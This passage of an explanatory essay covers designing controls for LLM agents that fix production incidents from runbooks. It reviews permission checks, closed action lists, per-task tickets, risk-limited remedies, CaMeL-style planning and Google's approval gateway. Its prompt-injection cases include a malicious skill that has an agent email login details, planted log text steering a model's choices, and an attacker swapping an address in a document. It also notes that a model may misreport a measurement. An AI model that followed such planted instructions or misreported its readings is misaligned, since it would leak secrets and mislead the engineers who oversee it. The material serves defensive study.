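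Suppose the tests show that all 100 connections are busy, with 70 held by the program that retries failed operations. They also show that the standby's last transaction is 40 minutes older than the primary's, and that the queue contains payments for goods the shop has already shipped. If a test returns no result, the agent should treat the precondition as unmet. A wrong result is harder to guard against, because the tests rely on measurements that can be wrong if a monitor stalls or an attacker tampers with them.

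The model then drafts a plan:

> Pause the retry program for ten minutes. It holds 70 of the database's 100 connections (database, 14:02), which is probably why checkouts are failing. The runbook, DB-17, does not include this step. If errors continue, restart the pool (DB-17, step 2). Do not fail over (DB-17, step 3), because the standby is 40 minutes behind (both databases, 14:03). Do not purge the queue (DB-17, step 4), because it holds unpaid orders.

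An engineer can check each part of this plan against its source. The word "probably" marks the diagnosis as an inference. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping inferences separate from observed facts, so that a guess isn't mistaken for a fact later in the investigation.

Nothing has changed in the system so far. Sharma and Shah would treat a model's output as "proposals rather than commands", and refuse any proposal that the rules don't clearly permit. For the shop, code outside the model could apply this rule to each write action *a*:

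permit(*a*) = *G*(*a*) and *C*(*a*, *ŝ*) and (*R*(*a*) or *H*(*a*))

*G*(*a*) is true if the principals have granted the agent this action, and *C*(*a*, *ŝ*) is true if the tool's preconditions hold in the measured state *ŝ*. *R*(*a*) is true if someone can reverse the action, and *H*(*a*) is true if an authorised person has approved it. Neither the text of DB-17 nor the model's explanation is an input, so an edit to the page can't make a forbidden action permitted.

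The code should read the lag itself immediately before the action, since the model might misreport the figure or the lag might change. Even so, the check permits any granted action whose conditions hold, including a useless one. If the real fault were a slow payment company and no precondition tested for that, the check would let the agent restart the pool repeatedly.

The agent can pause the retry program without approval because the shop can resume it. A failover would need a person's approval even with a current standby. The request should show the engineer a preview of the result, such as the number of orders missing from the standby, and her approval should cover only that database for the next few minutes. If the shop required approval for every write action, the engineer would see many harmless restarts for each failover and might stop reading the requests. Requiring approval only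 for irreversible steps helps, and so does watching for very short review times, which Zhao and colleagues list as a sign that people are accepting whatever the agent suggests.

After each step, the agent has to check whether the step worked. Google's AI Operator, which responds to alerts from the company's live systems, waits for a set period after a fix and finishes if the alert clears, according to Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues in *AI in SRE*. That test would be too weak for a failover at the shop, because switching to the lagging standby might clear the checkout alert and still lose 400 orders. The agent should compare order counts as well as error rates. A failover is also hard to reverse once the standby has accepted new orders, since switching back would leave them behind. The shop needs a tested way to merge the two sets of orders before it treats a failover as reversible.

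Finally, the software records that the agent paused a program that DB-17 doesn't mention and skipped steps 3 and 4. It sends the page's owner a suggested correction with the lag readings attached, which stays at a low trust grade until she reviews it. These records also help the shop judge the agent. If agents skip the same step in five incidents in a row, someone should find out whether the step is wrong or the agents share a mistake.

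### A closed list of actions

The simplest form of *G*(*a*) is a closed list. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built one for security monitoring, in which an agent reads alerts about possible attacks. Their model chooses one of six actions, such as blocking a network address, killing a process or disabling a user, and supplies the target, but it can't write commands. Ordinary software builds the command from a template people wrote in advance.

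Before sending a command, the software checks that the action is on the list, that the target has the right format, and that the finished command contains only approved programs and no suspicious characters. Text planted in a log might still influence which action and target the model chooses, but it can't introduce a new kind of command.

Koutidis and colleagues simulated three attacks, which produced 54 alerts. In response, a model with 14 billion parameters proposed 41 actions. After a password-guessing attack, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. It once proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong field, and the format check would have rejected that command. In the third attack, an intruder used a valid account, and the model proposed blocking the intruder's address four times when it should have disabled the account. The checks would have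 permitted those four proposals because they were on the list and had valid targets, but the intruder could have come back from another address.

The system was set to require manual approval, and it carried out none of the 41 actions. The test therefore shows what the model proposed, while what the checks would have done is a reasonable inference. Koutidis and colleagues also say the format check stops an attacker who steers the model towards a harmless target. But a pattern for network addresses matches the address of the shop's payment company just as well as an intruder's. To prevent that mistake, the shop would have to list the addresses that the agent may never block.

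Their best-known figure, a detection rate of 94.5%, comes from a separate model that screens each log entry for planted instructions before the main model reads it. This filter caught 189 of 200 attacks, compared with 50 for the main model alone, but the median time per request rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds. All 200 attacks came from general collections of harmful requests, so we can infer little from this result about planted evidence.

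A closed list also leaves out new remedies. If the shop's list contained only the write actions in DB-17, the agent could restart, fail over or purge, but it couldn't pause the retry program, which was the best fix. Koutidis and colleagues accept that fixes such as patching software need either a longer list or a person's approval. A longer list gives the model more ways to choose badly. The shop could instead let the agent describe an unlisted remedy for an engineer to carry out.

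### Checks written for each task

A fixed list also permits the same actions in every incident, so the agent could fail over the database during an unrelated fault. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) narrows the permissions for each task. In its example, a skill has an agent draft a report and email it to a named recipient. A malicious version adds an instruction to send the same recipient a file of login details. A list of approved recipients would allow both emails.

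Before the run, a model reads the task and the skill and proposes a "ticket", which is a set of conditions for that task. In the experiments, every outgoing message *e* had to meet three conditions:

*r*(*e*) = *s*

*c*(*x*(*e*)) = true

*n*(sent so far) + *n*(*e*) ≤ *L*

The message has to go to the task's recipient *s*, its content *x*(*e*) has to pass a test *c*, and the total amount sent has to stay within a limit *L*. Once the software has fixed the ticket, ordinary code applies it to every message. A ticket can only remove permissions or add conditions, so the set of actions it allows always lies within the set that the principals granted:

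Allow(ticket) ⊆ Allow(grants)

A malicious skill might influence the model that writes the ticket, but the ticket cannot permit more than the original grants do.

The code checks the effect of a command instead of the command itself. If a skill has the agent run a script that sends a file, a check on tool calls covers only the command that started the script. A runbook line such as "run fix_checkout.sh" poses the same problem, because that script might fail over the database and purge the queue. To catch this, the shop would put its checks at the database and the queue, because every such change has to go through them.

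Gao and colleagues paired malicious skills with benign versions and ran them on two agent frameworks, each with two models. They compared tickets against two baselines, a fixed list of recipients and no defence.

| Defence | Malicious runs in which a harmful message got out | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 0% |
| Fixed list | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Ticket | 0% | 0% |

Even the undefended rate is fairly low because in most malicious runs the agent never tried to send the harmful message. The fixed list failed when the attack used the task's own recipient, as in the report example.

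The samples were small. The 95% confidence interval for the share of benign runs that tickets blocked extends to 9.2%. When Gao and colleagues counted each pair of skills once instead of counting runs, the evidence for a difference between tickets and the fixed list was suggestive but weak (*p* = 0.06). The runs tested only outgoing messages, not restarts or failovers.

A more important limit for runbooks is that the task description already specified the recipient, the content and the amount, so the model mainly had to connect these conditions to lines in the skill. Its success doesn't show that a model could work out the right conditions for a repair, which the request "fix the checkout" doesn't include.

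Tickets still suggest a good way to use a runbook. For a failover, the shop's grants could require the named standby, a lag under five seconds and at most one failover per incident. The model could then add the five-minute wait from DB-17 to the ticket. The page could only add restrictions, not grant permissions. A bad page might add a restriction that blocked the right fix, a problem Gao and colleagues partly address. Their software tries each ticket on a valid delivery before finalizing it, and rejects the ticket if it would block that delivery. The shop could similarly check that each ticket still allowed a pool restart.

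### Choosing among remedies by risk

Several remedies may pass every check, and the agent then has to choose one. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, treat this as a choice that includes calling a person, waiting for more evidence and doing nothing. For each action *a* in state *s*, their software estimates three risks:

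risk(*s*, *a*) = (*b*, 1 − *ρ*, *u*)

The blast radius *b* is roughly the share of services that an action would disturb, *ρ* is the chance that someone could reverse the action, and *u* measures how much five models' predictions of the outcome differ. The software rejects an action if any of these values is outside its limit, then picks the remaining action with the best expected result. It carries out that action only if doing so scores better than calling a person.

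Keeping the risks separate preserves information that a single score would hide. In one of the paper's examples, restarting a database and clearing a cache each have a 70% chance of success. The restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a 0.25 chance of reversal, while clearing the cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a 0.98 chance of reversal.

In a worked case, a network fault cuts off a payment service. The runbook's preferred action is to restart the service, which could corrupt payments in progress. The software estimates three risks of a restart at 0.52, 0.59 and 0.38. The second, irreversibility, is above its limit of 0.55, so the software rejects the restart. It drains the service's connections instead, with risks of 0.21, 0.12 and 0.31, and the incident is over in 52 seconds.

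Dai and colleagues tested the method on a demonstration application with 41 services, using 11 kinds of injected fault and 12 possible actions. They compared it with a program that always took the runbook's top action for the type of fault. False remediations, meaning actions that failed or made things worse, fell from 18.3% to 11.2%. The share of incidents resolved rose from 76.1% to 78.6%, including incidents that a person resolved after the software escalated them.

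The runbook program never called a person for help, while the new method did so in 36.5% of decisions. The paper's definitions suggest that the false-remediation rate covers all decisions and that calling a person never counts as a failure. If so, the method acted in at most 63.5% of decisions, and at least 17.6% of its actions failed (0.112 / 0.635), which is hardly better than the runbook program's 18.3%. Most of its advantage over the runbook would then come from handing more than a third of decisions to people. Its false-remediation rate was still lower than that of other learning methods that called for help about as often (11.4% against 13.8% to 14.8%), so the separate risk estimates probably have some value.

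The method also calls for help less often when the on-call engineers are busy. When their workload was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, it called for help in only 2.8% of decisions. The risk limits still apply, but engineers are busy during a serious outage, when mistakes do more damage. The shop shouldn't let workload affect whether an irreversible step needs approval.

The risk estimates can also go out of date, because the software learns them from past incidents. If every failover before the shop's migration was easy to reverse, the software might rate the next one low-risk unless its inputs included the lag. Dai and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method, which estimates blast radius from a fixed map of the services.

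### Fixing the plan before reading the page

All these methods let retrieved text influence what the agent tries to do. In a stricter plan-then-execute design, the agent writes its full sequence of tool calls from the user's request before it reads any outside text, so an instruction planted in that text cannot add a step.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this idea. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model sees only the trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts values such as dates or addresses from untrusted text, but it can't call tools or send instructions to the first model. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

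Separating the models isn't enough, because planted text can still change a value the plan uses. If the plan is to find Bob's address in a document and email him a file, an attacker who edits the document can substitute their own address without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that checks these tags and allows or refuses the call. A policy could block sending a private file to an address that came from an untrusted document.

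According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent handles, and completed about as many tasks as agents did without it. Designs like CaMeL work best when the request itself determines the steps, as "Email Bob the minutes" does. An agent asked to "Fix the checkout" consults a runbook because the request doesn't tell it which steps to take.

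With that request, CaMeL's first model could plan to search the runbooks but couldn't base its plan on what the search found. The second model could read DB-17 and extract "five minutes" or the list of steps, but the interpreter would treat the list as a value and wouldn't carry it out. The first model could write a repair plan from general knowledge, but then the runbook would supply little more than numbers.

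That would give up much of the benefit of having procedures. Flow-of-Action, a system described by Zhao and colleagues, adds written procedures to an agent's loop of reasoning and tool calls. On a test system with injected faults, it located faults with 64.0% accuracy, compared with 35.5% for an ordinary agent loop.

One compromise is a menu. The first model writes a branch for every known remedy, and the second model reads the page and returns one name from a fixed set:

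```
choice = reader(page, options=["restart_pool", "fail_over", "ask_engineer"])
if choice == "fail_over" and lag("standby") <= 5:
    request_approval("fail_over")
```

The page can select a branch but can't create one, and the condition on the lag comes from the trusted plan. Like a closed list, this design doesn't let the agent pause the retry program, because that isn't one of the options. Anyone who can edit the page can influence which branch the agent takes.

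A second option is for a principal to approve one exact version of DB-17 as part of the request, so that the first model may read it while planning. This protects the plan from all other text but not from mistakes in DB-17. The approved page would work almost like a program again, because the plan would include the failover and would check the lag first only if the model or the principal had thought of it.

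The third option is to plan in two stages. The agent investigates freely with read-only tools, then commits to a plan before its first write action. If it learns something new afterwards, it has to submit a new plan to the same checks. Retrieved text can influence the plan, so this option lacks CaMeL's assurance that outside text can't add a step. The agent still can't exceed its permissions, because the policy check applies to every write action.

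The two-stage plan seems the best of the three for an advisory runbook, and the eight-stage design follows it. The plan relies on reading being harmless, which isn't always true. A search query sent to an outside website can carry customer data, so the shop should restrict the investigation to its own systems.

### What organisations have deployed and measured

Of the 22 systems in Zhao and colleagues' audit, fourteen gave advice, six investigated with read-only tools that they chose themselves, and two made changes on their own within preset limits. None carried out changes that a person had just approved, which is how the shop would handle a failover, so the audit offers no direct evidence on how well that arrangement works.

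One of the two that made changes is Nissist, which its developers tested with 20 on-call engineers on five incidents. The other, STRATUS, undoes changes that don't help. Its developers tested it on benchmarks and argue that it won't leave a system worse off as long as only one agent makes changes at a time, every undo works, and the risk of each action is bounded. At the shop, a failover would break the assumption that every undo works.

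The strongest evidence in the survey comes from Narya, an older system without a language model. It predicts failures in cloud machines and chooses from a small set of preventive actions. Its developers measured the results in live use over fifteen months. Zhao and colleagues attribute the quality of this evidence to the narrow choice of actions. They add that evidence becomes scarcer as systems are given more authority, because testing their actions in live use exposes customers to mistakes.

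Google gives its AI Operator, which that audit doesn't cover, more authority than most of the audited systems have. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that AI Operator fixes minor incidents by itself and asks an engineer to approve critical operations. It uses playbooks as an optional source of context, alongside measurements, written skills and examples of past investigations. This is close to using a runbook as advice, though they don't explain what happens when a playbook and a measurement conflict.

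AI Operator can't change live systems directly. It sends each proposed action to a separate gateway, which works out the exact parameters and does a dry run to predict the effects without changing anything. The gateway also checks that the action relates to an open incident and looks for other actions in progress. If the risk looks unusually high, the gateway sends the request to an engineer, even for an action that AI Operator could normally take alone. For example, moving traffic away from a group of servers may be safe at night but dangerous when regional traffic peaks. Engineers also have a "red button" that pauses every agent's actions at once.

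A gateway like this would stop the shop's failover only if someone had included the standby's lag in the dry run or the risk score. Otherwise the dry run might correctly predict that the standby would take over but not warn about the missing orders.

Google has published some results, mostly for tools that inform people. In a controlled comparison, showing engineers an AI-written hypothesis about an incident's cause cut the average time to contain the incident by 10%. Dashboards that assemble evidence for each incident cut that time by about 44% for the incidents they support, though the account doesn't describe how Google made that comparison. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, and Google compares its choices with those of experts, counting a fix as correct only if details such as the software version match exactly. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often AI Operator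 passes this test or how often its actions have made an incident worse.

They also argue against preserving engineers' skills in manual repair, and expect them to move on to designing safeguards. That may suit Google, but engineers who are asked to approve critical operations will find it hard to do so without practice. The shop could have its approvers carry out a planned failover occasionally, which would also show whether the standby was current.

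Zhao and colleagues recommend increasing an agent's authority in steps. The agent first works on recordings of past incidents, then investigates live ones without changing anything, then acts with approval, and acts alone only after repeated success. They would also withdraw authority when the system or its tools change significantly. Under that rule, the agent would have returned to read-only work on the database after the shop's migration until someone had retested it, and a test of the failover could have exposed the lag before any customer was affected.
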